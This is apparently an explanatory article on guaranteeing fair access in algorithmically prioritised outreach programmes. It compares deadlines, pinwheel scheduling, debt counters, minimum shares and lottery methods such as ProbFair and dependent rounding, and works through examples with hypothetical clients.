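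Chicago makes a similar guarantee for food inspections. Each year, the city assigns every food establishment a window and promises exactly one inspection within it. *Restless Multi-armed Bandits under Frequency and Window Constraints for Public Service Inspections* (2025) extends Whittle-index scheduling to guarantee both the windows and the number of inspections. This is compatible with the argument about separate scores, because the city assigns the windows and can coordinate them before anyone ranks the establishments.

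### First, last or at random

Prins and colleagues proposed a simpler method in their work on tuberculosis patients. It divides time into consecutive blocks of ν rounds and reserves enough rounds in each block to call everyone once. In a reserved round, staff call the highest-ranked people among those not yet called in that block. In the other rounds, they follow the ranking alone.

With 100 clients, 20 calls a week and blocks of ten weeks, the programme reserves five weeks in each block. Prins and colleagues suggested three ways to place them:

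- First reserves weeks 1 to 5, so everyone has had a call by the middle of the block.
- Last reserves weeks 6 to 10. Clients whom the ranking picked in weeks 1 to 5 already have their guaranteed call, and once everyone has had one, any remaining calls return to the ranking.
- Random scatters the reserved weeks through the block.

In the simulations by Herlihy and colleagues, Random lost the least benefit of the three when blocks were 10 or 18 rounds long. A likely reason is that it seldom suspends the ranking for several rounds in a row, so someone who lapses doesn't have to wait half a block.

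All three methods guarantee a call in each block rather than a maximum gap. With ten-week blocks, a client could wait up to 14 weeks between calls under First (from week 1 to week 15) and up to 19 weeks under Last or Random.

Shortening the blocks fixes this but leaves fewer calls for the ranking. To keep every gap within ten weeks, First needs blocks of six weeks, which leave one week in six for the ranking. Last and Random need blocks of five weeks, which leave none, so the programme goes back to calling everyone once every five weeks. Individual deadlines with a forward count would leave at least half the calls for the ranking under the same ten-week limit.

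### Different gaps for different people

A programme may want to promise some clients shorter gaps than others, for example because a nurse considers them at higher risk. The forward count is then not enough, because clients with short gaps come due again before the others have had a turn.

Computer scientists study this as pinwheel scheduling. One worker serves one person per round, and person i must get help at least once in every a_i rounds, for ever. Gasieniec, Smith and Wild (2021), in *Towards the 5/6-Density Conjecture of Pinwheel Scheduling*, define the density of such a problem as the sum of the inverse gaps:

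density = 1/a_1 + 1/a_2 + … + 1/a_n

This density is the committed share for a single worker, so it must not exceed 1. Gaps of 2, 4 and 4 have a density of exactly 1, and the worker can meet them by repeating the order A, B, A, C.

No schedule can meet gaps of 2, 3 and 100 for three people A, B and C, even though the density is only 0.843. Suppose the worker sees C in some round. A must get help in at least one of any two consecutive rounds, so she needs both the round before C's and the round after it. B then gets no help in those three rounds, which breaks her limit. The same argument applies even if C needs only one visit in a thousand rounds.

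A and B alone have a density of 5/6. In 1993, Chan and Chin conjectured that every set of whole-number gaps with a density of 5/6 or less has a timetable. Gasieniec and colleagues confirmed this for up to 12 people, and Akitoshi Kawamura proved it in full in *Proof of the Density Threshold Conjecture for Pinwheel Scheduling* (2026), a result first announced in 2024. The proof reduces the problem to a finite set of cases, which a computer checked. According to *Finite Pinwheel Covering* (2026), nobody has found a proof that doesn't use a computer. *A Simple Computer-Assisted Proof of the 5/6-Bound for Real-Period Pinwheel Scheduling* (2026) extends the result to gaps that are not whole numbers.

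Above a density of 5/6, a programme has to check its particular gaps, and recent papers prove that the general problem is NP-hard. However, Kawamura's computer search found that only two kinds of case fail just above the threshold: gaps of 2, 3 and any other number, and gaps of 3, 4, 4 and any other number. Kawamura also conjectures that programmes need less slack when the shortest gap is longer. If the shortest gap is m weeks, a density of up to 1 − (m − 1)/(m(m + 1)) should be enough, which is 85% for four weeks and about 92% for ten.

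Kawamura's theorem covers one worker, but a programme with 20 weekly calls can apply it by dividing its clients into 20 lists, one for each call. Suppose the programme promises 20 clients a call every four weeks, 40 clients every eight weeks and 40 clients every ten weeks, which takes 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 calls a week. Each list gets one four-week client, two eight-week clients and two ten-week clients. Its density is 0.7, so the theorem guarantees a timetable.

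A schedule is easy to write here if the programme treats the ten-week clients as eight-week clients, because each list can then repeat every eight weeks. The four-week client gets the calls in weeks 1 and 5, the other four clients get those in weeks 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the calls in weeks 7 and 8 are left for the ranking. Starting the lists in different weeks spreads out these unreserved calls, which average five a week across all the lists.

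### Holidays, absences and slack

All these rules assume that staff make the calls. Suppose the office closes for two weeks without preparing. Deadlines were spread evenly before the closure, and the ranking had picked none of the clients coming due. When the office reopens, staff use every call to catch up, taking the earliest deadlines first.

| Promised gap | Committed share | Clients called late because of the closure |
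|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 100% | 100 |
| 6 weeks | 83% | 100 |
| 8 weeks | 63% | about 50 |
| 10 weeks | 50% | 30 |

A committed share of 83% is less safe than it looks because it leaves only three or four spare calls a week, and the programme misses every client's deadline before it catches up. If the longest allowed gap is ten weeks, the programme catches up within two weeks.

If the programme knows about the closure in advance, it can call people early. It then needs to fit 100 calls into any period as long as the promised gap, including the weeks it will lose:

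promised gap ≥ (clients / weekly calls) + weeks lost in any such period

For a two-week closure this gives 5 + 2 = 7 weeks. Seven weeks is therefore the shortest limit on gaps that a programme can keep through the holiday, however well it plans.

The closure also bunches later deadlines together. With a ten-week gap, the staff make 20 catch-up calls in each of the first two weeks after reopening. Unless the ranking selects those clients sooner, they come due again ten weeks later, 20 a week for two weeks, after two weeks in which nobody is due. The programme can just manage this load, but if one caller were sick, some clients would get their calls late.

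Unplanned absences are harder to handle than holidays because the software may have already used the spare calls on the ranking. The programme can allow for absences by running the forward count with fewer calls than it expects to make. If five staff make four calls each a week, planning for 16 calls means that one of them can be away at any time without breaking the promise. In a normal week, the other four calls go to the ranking. The lower figure also makes staff start earlier on a cluster of deadlines, which spreads the calls over more weeks.

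Waiting for the deadline is riskier still if the programme promises conversations rather than attempts. When clients answer 60% of calls, a single attempt in the final week fails 40% of the time. If staff start two weeks earlier and call once a week, they will still not have reached about 6% of clients by their deadlines, assuming each call has the same independent chance of success.

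## Guaranteeing a minimum share over the long run

Instead of setting deadlines, a programme can promise each client a call in at least a minimum share, r, of weeks, averaged over a long period, and let the software choose the weeks. A share of 0.1 requires no more calls than a maximum gap of ten weeks, but the software can save a client's calls while she is doing well and use them when she lapses.

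The idea comes from wireless networks. An access point decides which devices may transmit, and a device that adds little to total throughput might rarely get a turn, so engineers guarantee each one a minimum delivery rate. Li, Liu and Ji (2019), in *Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints*, generalized this rule to bandits. They suggest it for advertisers who have paid for a minimum number of displays and for workers on crowdsourcing platforms. *Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) applies a minimum rate to software that assigns tasks to people with different skills, because people who see one colleague chosen every time may stop accepting the system.

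### The debt counter

Li and colleagues keep a running count of the calls the programme owes each client, which engineers call a virtual queue. The debt, Q, rises by r every week, falls by 1 after a week with a call (a = 1), and never goes below zero:

Q(t) = max{Q(t − 1) + r − a(t − 1), 0}

The software adds the debt to the client's index, multiplied by a weight V, and staff call the clients with the highest totals:

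score = Q + V × index

Suppose Bina has a floor of 0.1 and an index of 0.2, and a client with no debt needs an index of 0.7 to make the week's list. With V = 2, the cut-off is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. Bina's index contributes 0.4, so she gets a call when her debt reaches 1, after about ten weeks. With V = 10, the cut-off is 7 and her index contributes 2, so her debt must reach 5, which takes about 50 weeks. In general:

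weeks until the first call ≈ V × (cut-off index − her index) / r

After that, each call reduces her debt by 1, and she needs another ten weeks to build it up again. She therefore gets a call every ten weeks whatever V is, so her long-run share is 0.1.

| V | First call after | Calls in the first 100 weeks | Calls in the first 1,000 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 weeks | 9 | 99 |
| 10 | 50 weeks | 5 | 95 |
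| 20 | 100 weeks | 0 | 90 |

The programme never makes up for the slow start. With V = 10, Bina stays between four and five calls behind for as long as she is enrolled. This hardly affects her average over 1,000 weeks, but if she leaves after a year, she will have had one call instead of five.

A simple remedy is to start the counters above zero. If the programme spreads the Binas' starting debts evenly between 4 and 5, they all get a first call within about ten weeks, even with V = 10. But this doesn't help a client whose index drops later. Someone who has received calls on merit for a year has no debt, so if her index then falls from 0.7 to 0.2, she waits 50 weeks for her next call.

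The counter handles crowding better than a deadline rule does. If all 80 clients like Bina reach the cut-off in the same week, staff call 20 of them and the others' debts keep rising until their turn comes. The counter also works when clients are absent. Li and colleagues allow for arms that are unavailable in some rounds, and a client who spends a month in hospital builds up debt that gives her priority when she returns.

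### Choosing the weight

A larger V brings the programme closer to the highest total benefit but makes it slower to clear its debts. Li and colleagues prove a limit on each effect. If there are N people and k calls per round, and each call is worth at most 1, the average loss per round from meeting the floors is at most N/(2V), plus a loss from learning that shrinks over time. The total debt, averaged over the long run, is at most (N/2 + V × k)/ε, where ε is the amount by which the programme could raise every floor and still meet them all.

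These bounds show the direction of the trade-off better than its size. With 100 clients and 20 calls, the first bound allows a loss of 5 a week at V = 10 and 25 a week at V = 2, although the most that could be lost is 20. If ε is about 0.1, the second bound allows an average debt of 25 calls per client at V = 10, far more than the four or five in Bina's case.

The arms in Li and colleagues' model also have no states that change, so each score uses an estimate of the arm's average reward instead of a Whittle index. The argument about debt still applies to real clients because it only requires scores to stay within fixed limits, but the argument about lost benefit does not, because calling a client changes what later calls can do for her.

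Their simulation shows how slowly the debt counter can make up a shortfall. The software could play up to two of three arms in each round. The least rewarding arm had a floor of 50% of rounds, but software that ignored the floors played it in only 40%. With the debt counter, the software had met every floor by round 20,000 at all four weights tested, from 1 to 1,000. But with a weight of 1,000, the least rewarding arm stayed below its floor until about round 10,000. That many rounds would take ten seconds if each lasted a millisecond, or about 192 years if each lasted a week.

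### Keeping up at every date

*Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) guarantees each arm a minimum share throughout the run. By the end of every round t, each arm must have had at least r × t pulls, rounded down. If r = 0.1 and each round is a week, a client must have had at least one call by the end of week 10 and at least two by the end of week 20.

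Before each round, the algorithm by Patil and colleagues checks whether anyone has fallen behind their guaranteed minimum share by more than a set tolerance. If so, it picks the person furthest behind. Otherwise, it follows whatever ranking or learning method the programme already uses. Patil and colleagues prove that nobody falls short by more than the tolerance, which can be zero. The proof applies when one person is chosen per round and every minimum is below an equal share. A programme with 100 clients and 20 weekly calls could use the algorithm by dividing clients into 20 lists of five, making one call per list each week, and setting each client's minimum below 20% of their list's calls.

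In a simulation with three arms and floors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25, this rule never fell short of the floors, while the debt counter's shortfall grew for a time before disappearing. In a separate test with ten arms, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward. The stronger guarantee therefore seems to lose little extra reward when the floors are modest.

However, the rule lets early calls count against later ones. If Asha gets ten calls in her first ten weeks, the programme doesn't owe her another until week 110. The debt counter avoids this because it can't go below zero, so her early calls don't build up credit. Her debt starts rising again in the first week without a call.

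### Building the share into the plan

Neither method plans around how a client's state will change. Wang, Xiong and Li (2024), in *Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints*, add minimum shares to the restless bandit itself. The exact problem is too large to solve, so they first relax it by requiring the programme to stay within its budget on average rather than every week.

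This turns the problem into a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation that computers solve quickly. Its unknowns are the shares of weeks that each client spends in each state with a call and without one. For 100 clients with two states, there are only 400 of them. The solution maximises total benefit subject to these conditions:

- Calls across all clients average no more than k a week.
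- Each client gets a call in at least a share r of weeks.
- Each client enters each state as often as she leaves it.
- Each client's shares add up to 1.

With one call a week to split between Asha and Bina and a floor of 0.1 calls a week each, the best plan is to call Asha whenever she is not engaged and in 87% of the weeks when she is. Bina gets the remaining 0.1 calls a week. Asha is engaged in 78% of weeks, down from 83%, and Bina in 22%, up from 20%.

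The relaxed plan might call both women in one week and neither in the next, so the software still needs a rule for choosing whom to call each week. Wang and colleagues calculate a "fair index" for each client, which is the share of her weeks in her present state that include a call. The software picks the client with the highest index.

For Asha and Bina, this last step undoes the guarantee. Asha's fair index is 1 when she is not engaged and 0.87 when she is, while Bina's is about 0.1, so Asha ranks first every week and Bina never gets a call. A larger population doesn't help, because 20 people like Asha would outrank 20 people like Bina for 20 calls.

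The ranking works better when people have more states and calls help much more in some states than in others. The plan can then give a person all her calls in the states where they help most, and her fair index in those states is 1. A programme with only two states should treat the fractions as chances and draw lots, so that Bina has about a 10% chance of a call each week.

### When the software has to learn

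Wang and colleagues also consider the case where people's responses to calls are unknown. Their algorithm, Fair-UCRL, divides time into episodes. At the start of each one, it estimates everyone's transition probabilities from past records and puts a margin of error around each estimate. It then solves the linear programme using the most favourable values within those margins, which makes it more likely to try calls whose effects are uncertain.

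The margins shrink slowly. In a programme with 100 clients and two states, after about 100 weeks and with the error setting at 0.05, the published formula gives a margin of about 0.26 for an estimate based on 100 calls. That is larger than the effect being estimated, since a call raises Bina's chance of being engaged by only 0.1. At her floor, she would also need 1,000 weeks to receive 100 calls. Pooling the records of all 80 clients like Bina would produce 100 calls in about 13 weeks, but even 1,000 pooled calls would leave a margin of about 0.08. Floors do at least guarantee a steady supply of records on people a plain ranking would never call.

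The paper bounds both the reward lost compared with a good policy that knows everyone's behaviour and each person's shortfall, which is T × r minus the calls she has had. With high probability, both grow no faster than roughly the square root of T. A bound that allows a client to be five calls short after 100 weeks would therefore allow ten after 400 weeks, although the average shortfall would fall from 0.05 to 0.025 calls a week. The argument also seems to require the weekly ranking to meet the floors in the estimated model, and Asha and Bina's case shows that it may not.

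These shortfalls are avoidable, because a floor on calls doesn't depend on anything the software has to learn. Wang and colleagues' own variant, G-Fair-UCRL, starts each episode by giving each client her guaranteed calls, in random order. With 20-week episodes and floors of 0.1, each client gets two calls in the first ten weeks, and in the other ten it assigns calls by ranking.

One simulation had 300 arms in three classes, with floors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and 100 pulls per round, so the committed share was 60%. Fair-UCRL lost less reward than the methods it was tested against, including a version of Li and Varakantham's deadline rule. The arms shown eventually met their floors, though one was still below its floor after 6,500 rounds.

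A test based on sleep apnoea patients is harder to interpret. It had 20 patients, five interventions per round and a floor described as a random number between 0.1 and 0.7. If the researchers drew a separate floor for each patient, meeting all the floors would have taken about eight interventions per round, but only five were available. If they used one number for everyone, it had to be 0.25 or less to be achievable. The paper reports that the floor was met after a time, but it shows results for only two randomly chosen patients, so it doesn't establish that all 20 received their floor.

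### A score that includes the floor

The linear programme covers everyone at once, so the software has to solve it again whenever someone joins or leaves. *Restless Bandits with Individual Penalty Constraints* (Zamir and Hou, 2026) instead builds the guaranteed minimum into each person's own score, called the Penalty-Optimal Whittle index.

A client's ordinary Whittle index is the largest penalty for calling her at which a call is still worthwhile. The penalty has the same effect as a bonus for leaving her alone. A floor adds a second quantity, a reward that offsets the penalty for a client who would otherwise get too few calls. The penalty and the reward are Lagrange multipliers, the first for the budget and the second for the floor. Each client then has two numbers, so there is no single score to rank.

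Zamir and Hou calculate the credit from the charge, so it is no longer a separate number. For each possible charge, they find the smallest credit at which the client's own best plan meets her floor. Her index in a given state is then the highest charge at which she should still get a call, with the credit adjusting as the charge rises.

The method works for any guarantee that can be written as a limit on an average penalty. If the guarantee is a call in at least a fraction r of weeks, the penalty is 1 in each week without a call and 0 otherwise, and its average must not exceed 1 − r. The method can also limit how often a device transmits, to save its battery.

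A floor on calls makes a client's index infinite in at least one state. She is due her share of calls however high the charge goes, so the credit must rise with the charge. Zamir and Hou therefore cap the credit, at 5 in the simulation of minimum shares.

In that simulation, a base station serves four users, one at a time. In each time slot, each user's signal takes one of 50 levels at random. Serving a user delivers a base amount of data (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9) plus 0.02 for each level. The two weakest users each have a floor of 35% of the slots and the other two each have a floor of 5%, which commits 80% of the slots in total. With many copies of each user and a matching number of slots, these settings give the following shares.

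| Base amount | Promised share | Share if the station ignores floors | Share under the best plan with floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 35% | 0% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 13% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 33% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 53% | 25% |

To achieve the figures in the last column, the index adds 5 to the weakest user's ordinary score at the best 18 of the 50 signal levels and leaves her score at the other levels unchanged. This puts her ahead of anyone without such a boost about 35% of the time, at the moments when serving her delivers the most data. The remaining slots go to the users with the highest ordinary scores. The best plan delivers about 12% less data than the station could without floors.

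Zamir and Hou averaged 20 runs of 10,000 slots each. Their index delivered almost exactly as much data as the best plan, and violations of the floors disappeared as they added copies of the users. A debt-counter policy met the floors but delivered less data, by an amount that depends on the weight V. The deadline rule also delivered less.

The guarantee is proved only in the limit, as the numbers of users and slots grow together. With four users and one slot, boosted users often compete for the same slot. Under the published settings, the weakest user would get about 21% of slots instead of 35%. A small programme would also need a debt counter or deadlines.

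The proof also assumes that the system settles into the same pattern wherever it starts, and that some cut-off score has exactly as many people above it as there are slots. Bina's case doesn't meet the second condition. A call does her equal good in both states, so a score based only on her state can't be used to select her for one week in ten. Under the published rule for ties, she and the 79 people identical to her would all have the same boosted score every week. If the software broke ties in a fixed order, those at the end could never get a call.

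Because a score depends only on the person's own model and floor, the software can calculate it once and keep it when others join or leave. But the scores don't show whether a programme is overcommitted. If 200 more clients enrol and the budget can no longer cover everyone's floor, nobody's score changes, so staff have to check the committed share separately.

Zamir and Hou also trained a neural network to learn the index without a model of each user's behaviour. It came close to the calculated index, but each training run took 400,000 rounds, so a service that makes weekly decisions could train the network only on simulated clients.

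### Long waits within a kept average

A programme can keep all these promises and still leave someone without a call for a long time. If the plan reserves a client's calls for weeks when she lapses, she may go most of a year without one because she seems engaged. That is harmless if the record is right, but she may seem engaged only because someone else is listening to her messages.

Wu and Li (2025), in *On the Regularity and Fairness of Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit*, add a second counter, Z, for the number of rounds since a person last received a reward. With a weight c on this counter, the score becomes:

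score = Q + c × Z + V × index

Suppose V = 10, and compare Bina with a client who has a weekly call, no debt and an index of 0.7. The first gap is roughly:

weeks between calls ≈ [c + V × (cut-off index − her index)] / (r + c)

With c = 0, this gives the 50-week wait found earlier. With c = 0.5, it gives 5.5/0.6, or about nine weeks. Since calls happen in whole weeks, Bina gets one every ten weeks from the start. A small weight is enough to remove the long wait, but with a weight as large as c = 2, each of the 80 Binas would reach the cut-off every four weeks, which would use all 20 calls.

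The trade-off also appears in Wu and Li's bounds. Over T rounds, one setting without the extra counter limits the average time since the last reward to order T^(1/2) and the total loss of reward to about the same order. Adding the counter with a weight of order T^(1/6) lowers the bound on the average time since the last reward to T^(1/3) but raises the bound on lost reward to T^(2/3). For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first bound falls from 1,000 to 100 rounds, while the bound on lost reward rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Wu and Li don't know whether a better trade-off is possible.

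They also prove a simple link between debt and waiting. If both counters start at zero, then at any time:

Z ≤ (1 + Q) / r

With a floor of 0.1, a person with a debt of 1 has waited at most 20 weeks, and one with a debt of 5 has waited at most 60. Each further week without a reward adds at least 0.1 to the debt, so the wait can't become long without the debt becoming large too.

Both counters in this method record rewards rather than attempts. If a phone service defines a reward as an answered call, an unanswered call neither reduces the client's debt nor resets her waiting time, which suits a programme that promises conversations.

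Wu and Li also show how to make up for the slow start. They add slightly more than the promised share to each person's debt every round, and they prove that the expected shortfall is zero after enough rounds. Suppose V = 10 again, with no weight on waiting, and Bina's debt rises by 0.11 a week instead of 0.1. After her first call she gets 0.11 calls a week, which makes up the missing five calls by about week 500. If her debt rises by 0.15 a week, she catches up by about week 100, but planning for everyone at that rate commits 75% of the budget instead of 50%.

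Zamir and Hou instead include the time since a person's last service in her state and limit its average. Both methods make long waits less common, but neither sets a maximum wait that the programme can promise a client. To keep such a promise, staff need to make overdue calls first, as under a maximum gap, and use the scores to assign the rest. The same calls can count towards both the maximum gap and the minimum share. If each client has a maximum gap of ten weeks and a minimum share of 0.15, the calls that prevent long gaps already supply 0.1 of that 0.15. Meeting both guarantees takes 15 of the 20 weekly calls, the same number as meeting the minimum share alone.

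## Guaranteeing a chance in every round: lotteries

A client with a minimum share can go many weeks with no prospect of a call. Under a probabilistic floor, she has at least a stated chance every week, however many calls she has had before. The programme can also cap anyone's chance, so that nobody is certain of a call every week. If the floor is ℓ, the ceiling is u and client i's chance is p_i, the rule is:

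ℓ ≤ p_i ≤ u for every client, and p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N = k

The chances add up to the budget because their sum is the average number of calls a week. Like any common floor, ℓ can't be above k/N, which is 0.2 here, and u can't be below k/N. If ℓ = 0.1, the software has ten calls a week left to raise some clients' chances.

### How ProbFair sets the chances

Herlihy and colleagues call their lottery ProbFair. It gives each client a fixed weekly chance of getting help and sets these chances to maximize the total number of weeks in which clients are engaged. This requires knowing how often a client would be engaged at each possible chance, p.

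Let R be the chance that a client who is not engaged returns the next week, and S the chance that an engaged client stays. Each is an average of her figures with and without a call. For Asha:

R = 0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p

S = 0.6 × (1 − p) + 0.9 × p

Over the long run, her share of engaged weeks, f, settles at a level that stays the same from one week to the next, so f = f × S + (1 − f) × R. Solving for f gives:

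f(p) = R / (1 − S + R)

With p = 0.6, R is 0.34 and S is 0.78, so Asha is engaged in 0.34/0.56, or 61%, of weeks.

The shape of this curve differs between people. Suppose a third client, Chitra, behaves like the other two when none of them gets calls. A call only raises her chance of returning from 0.1 to 0.2, but raises her chance of staying engaged from 0.6 to 0.9.

| Chance of a call each week | Asha's engaged weeks | Bina's engaged weeks | Chitra's engaged weeks |
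|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 22% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 30% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 78% | 38% | 59% |

Asha has diminishing returns because calls keep her engaged more of the time, and a call does less for her when she is engaged. Chitra has increasing returns because calls also keep her engaged, but a call does more for her in that state. Bina gains the same from every call. Herlihy and colleagues prove that, in a model with two states, each person's curve bends in only one direction. The direction depends on whether a call does more for the person when she is engaged or when she is not.

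ProbFair therefore divides the clients into two groups. The first contains those with diminishing or constant returns, and the second those with increasing returns. It then works as follows:

1. It splits the budget between the groups, leaving each enough for its floors.
2. In the first group, it raises chances wherever a small increase adds the most engaged weeks. It stops when everyone between the floor and the ceiling would gain equally from a little more.
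3. In the second group, it gives as many people as possible the ceiling and leaves the others on the floor. At most one person gets a chance in between.
4. It repeats this for other splits of the budget, in small steps, and keeps the best.

The programme with 20 Ashas and 80 Binas needs only the second step, because raising an Asha's chance adds more than twice as much as raising a Bina's, even when the Asha's chance is already close to 1. With no ceiling below 1, each Bina therefore gets a chance of 0.1, using eight calls in total, and each Asha gets 0.6, using the other 12. A ceiling of 0.5 would raise each Bina's chance to 0.125.

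The third step follows from increasing returns. If two Chitras share one call a week and each has a chance of 0.5, they are engaged for a combined 0.75 weeks per calendar week. If one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, the total is 0.82. Similarly, whenever two people in the group both have chances between the floor and the ceiling, the programme can improve the plan by moving some chance from one to the other. If one of them would gain more from a small increase, she should receive it. If they would gain equally, moving a little in either direction still helps, because the person who receives it gains at a rising rate and the other loses at a falling one.

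Suppose ten people like Chitra share three calls a week, and each person's weekly chance of a call must be between 0.1 and 0.8. Seven get 0.1, two get 0.8 and one gets the remaining 0.7. Some therefore have eight times the chance of others, although all ten are identical, and ProbFair never changes who has the higher chances. The programme could reassign them, perhaps every six months. That would lose few engaged weeks, because these clients' engagement adjusts to a new chance within a few weeks.

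The published method can also pick the wrong person for the in-between chance, though it keeps the floors. It first gives the ceiling to the people who would gain most from moving there from the floor, then picks the in-between person from the rest. Suppose Chitra and another client, Devi, share 1.4 calls a week with limits of 0.1 and 0.9, so one gets 0.9 and the other 0.5. Without calls, Devi behaves like the others, but a call raises her chance of returning to 0.33 and of staying to 0.84. The method gives Devi the 0.9 because she would gain slightly more than Chitra from moving from 0.1 to 0.9, and the two women are engaged for a total of 1.00 weeks per calendar week. Swapping their chances would raise the total to 1.03, because Chitra loses much more than Devi from getting 0.5 instead of 0.9. Software can avoid the mistake, and still keep the floors, by trying each person in the in-between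 place and ranking only the others.

### Drawing exactly 20 names

The programme cannot toss a separate weighted coin for each client. If 20 clients each had a 0.6 chance and 80 each had a 0.1 chance, the number of winners would average 20 but would typically differ from that by three or four. ProbFair instead uses dependent rounding, a method published in 2001 by Aravind Srinivasan, a computer scientist who later helped design ProbFair. The method takes two clients at a time and shifts probability from one to the other until at least one of them has a chance of 0 or 1. The sum of their chances stays the same, and the direction of each shift is random, with odds set so that each client's overall chance is exactly as planned.

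Suppose clients A, B, C and D have chances of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the staff can make two calls.

1. A and B have 1.4 between them. With probability 2/3, A gets a call and B is left with 0.4. Otherwise B gets a call and A is left with 0.4.
2. C and D have 0.6 between them. With probability 2/3, C takes all of it and D is out. Otherwise D takes it and C is out.
3. One client now has 0.4 and another has 0.6. A final draw at those odds decides who gets the second call.

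A's overall chance is 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.8, as planned, and the same check works for the other three. Separate coins would have produced exactly two winners only 43% of the time.

A fixed rounding rule would not guarantee everyone a chance. *Optimal rounding under integer constraints* (2015) compares such a rule with dependent rounding for one place and three candidates with shares of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. Dependent rounding picks each candidate with a probability equal to their share, but rounding to the nearest possible whole numbers always picks the first.

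Dependent rounding also tends to spread calls out. According to *Proportional Approval Voting, Harmonic k-median, and Negative Association* (2017), the probability that everyone in a given set misses out is no higher than with separate coin flips. If ten clients in a village each have a 0.1 chance, the probability that none of them gets a call in a given week is therefore at most 35%. *Dependent Randomized Rounding for Matroid Polytopes and Applications* (2009) explains that the sum stays fixed at each step, so one person can gain only if another loses.

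The order of pairing can matter, though. In the example, C and D can never both get a call, because the second step always eliminates one of them. The software should shuffle the list before each draw so that this doesn't happen to the same two people every week.

### How long an unlucky client waits

At a chance of 0.1 a week, Bina gets a call every ten weeks on average, and half her waits last seven weeks or less. But each draw is independent, so a client who has just missed 20 weeks has the same 0.1 chance as one who got a call last week. Bina's probability of getting no call is 35% over ten weeks and still 6.5% (0.9^26) over 26. A programme that wants to be 99% sure of calling a particular client at least once has to allow 44 weeks. To be 99% sure of reaching all 80 clients like Bina, it has to allow 86.

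The 6.5% also understates how often long waits happen, because it refers to one particular half-year. Over a full year, a client has a 23% chance of going 26 weeks in a row without a call at some point. With 80 clients at the floor, about 18 would wait that long within the year, even though the programme kept its promise every week.

Raising the floor enough to make long gaps rare would take many more calls. To bring the chance of ten weeks without a call down to 1%, each client would need a weekly chance of 0.37, which means 37 calls a week for 100 clients. With 20 calls a week, even an equal lottery would leave each client with an 11% chance of no call in ten weeks, whereas a rota would reach everyone every five weeks.

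A proposal for the European Commission had the same problem on a larger scale. *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins* (Gölz, Peters and Procaccia, 2022) describes how two political scientists suggested cutting the Commission to 15 members and drawing lots every five years to decide which of the 27 member states would nominate them, with better odds for larger states. In a later simulation, it took 30 lotteries, or 150 years, before there was a 99% probability that every state had sent at least one commissioner.

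### Adding a maximum gap

The simplest repair is to combine the lottery with a deadline. When a client's longest allowed gap is about to run out, her chance becomes 1 for that week, even if the programme normally caps chances below 1. The software lowers the chances of those above the floor so that all the chances still add up to 20, then draws the remaining names as before. Everyone still has at least a 0.1 chance every week, so the programme keeps both promises.

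The deadline uses more calls. Each call won in the draw restarts the client's count, so she gets more calls than either promise alone requires. The table shows the effect for the 80 Binas.

| Weekly chance | Longest gap | Calls a week to the 80 clients | Share of their calls forced by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No limit | 8.0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 26 weeks | 8.6 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 20 weeks | 9.1 | 14% |
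| 0.1 | 10 weeks | 12.3 | 39% |
| 0.082 | 20 weeks | 8.0 | 20% |

A 26-week limit rules out the longest waits and requires little more than half an extra call a week. A ten-week limit requires more than four extra calls a week, which would otherwise go to clients like Asha. A programme can also set a limit without adding calls by slightly lowering the weekly chance, as the last row shows. With the same eight calls, it can guarantee a weekly chance of 0.082 and no gap longer than 20 weeks, which most clients would probably prefer to a chance of 0.1 with no limit.

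Deadlines that fall together are harder to manage with the lottery, because clients who are not due must still get their 0.1 chance of a call. If F clients have forced calls, the promised chances add up to F + 0.1 × (100 − F), which exceeds the 20 weekly calls once F reaches 12. The staff should therefore assume 11 calls a week instead of 20 when they do the forward count described for rotation rules.

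Gölz and colleagues propose another solution, cumulative rounding, which links the draws for successive weeks. A client who gets a call one week is less likely to get one in the weeks that follow. By the end of any week, her total number of calls equals the sum of her chances so far, rounded up or down. With a chance of 0.1 a week, she has had exactly one call by week 10 and exactly two by week 20. The longest possible gap between calls runs from week 1 to week 20, and the 80 clients need only eight calls a week. For the Commission, this method would guarantee each state a commissioner within 55 years, instead of making this 99% likely within 150 years.

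But with the guarantee, a person's chance in a given week depends on earlier draws. Before the schedule starts, Bina has a 0.1 chance of a call in each week. Once she gets a call in week 3, her chance is zero until week 11. A programme that promises a real chance every week, whatever has happened so far, therefore needs separate weekly draws and deadlines. If the aim is only to share out a fixed number of calls without favouritism, cumulative rounding does that with fewer long waits. It draws the results for all the weeks at once, so it needs each week's chances in advance.

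### Resisting pressure and learning from the draws

Besides being fair, lotteries give people less reason to fight over small differences. Gölz and colleagues note that New York lost a seat in the US House of Representatives after the 2020 census but would have kept it with 89 more residents. Massachusetts and Utah went to court over similar results from earlier censuses. If a lottery had settled the fractional seats, 89 more residents would have raised New York's expected number of seats by only 0.0001. Under a ranking, caseworkers have the same kind of incentive to exaggerate a client's need. If only the top 20 people get a call, moving a client from 21st place to 20th guarantees them one.

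Lotteries do not automatically remove this incentive. Research funders in several countries now accept the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots among the rest. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) found that changing one review by one point in such lotteries could move a candidate into or out of the middle group, changing their chance of selection by more than 0.3. ProbFair has the same weakness among people with increasing returns, since a slightly different estimate can move someone from the floor to the ceiling.

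Goldberg and colleagues propose that each person's chance rise in a straight line with their score, between limits of 0 and 1. In one example, four candidates for two places get chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. A programme could add a floor by changing the limits to 0.1 and 0.9. The chances would then be 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, which still add up to two. This method ignores how each person's benefit changes with repeated calls, but it is easy to explain, and nobody can gain much from a small change in a score. Staff must accept the first draw, because someone who can repeat it in private can choose the result.

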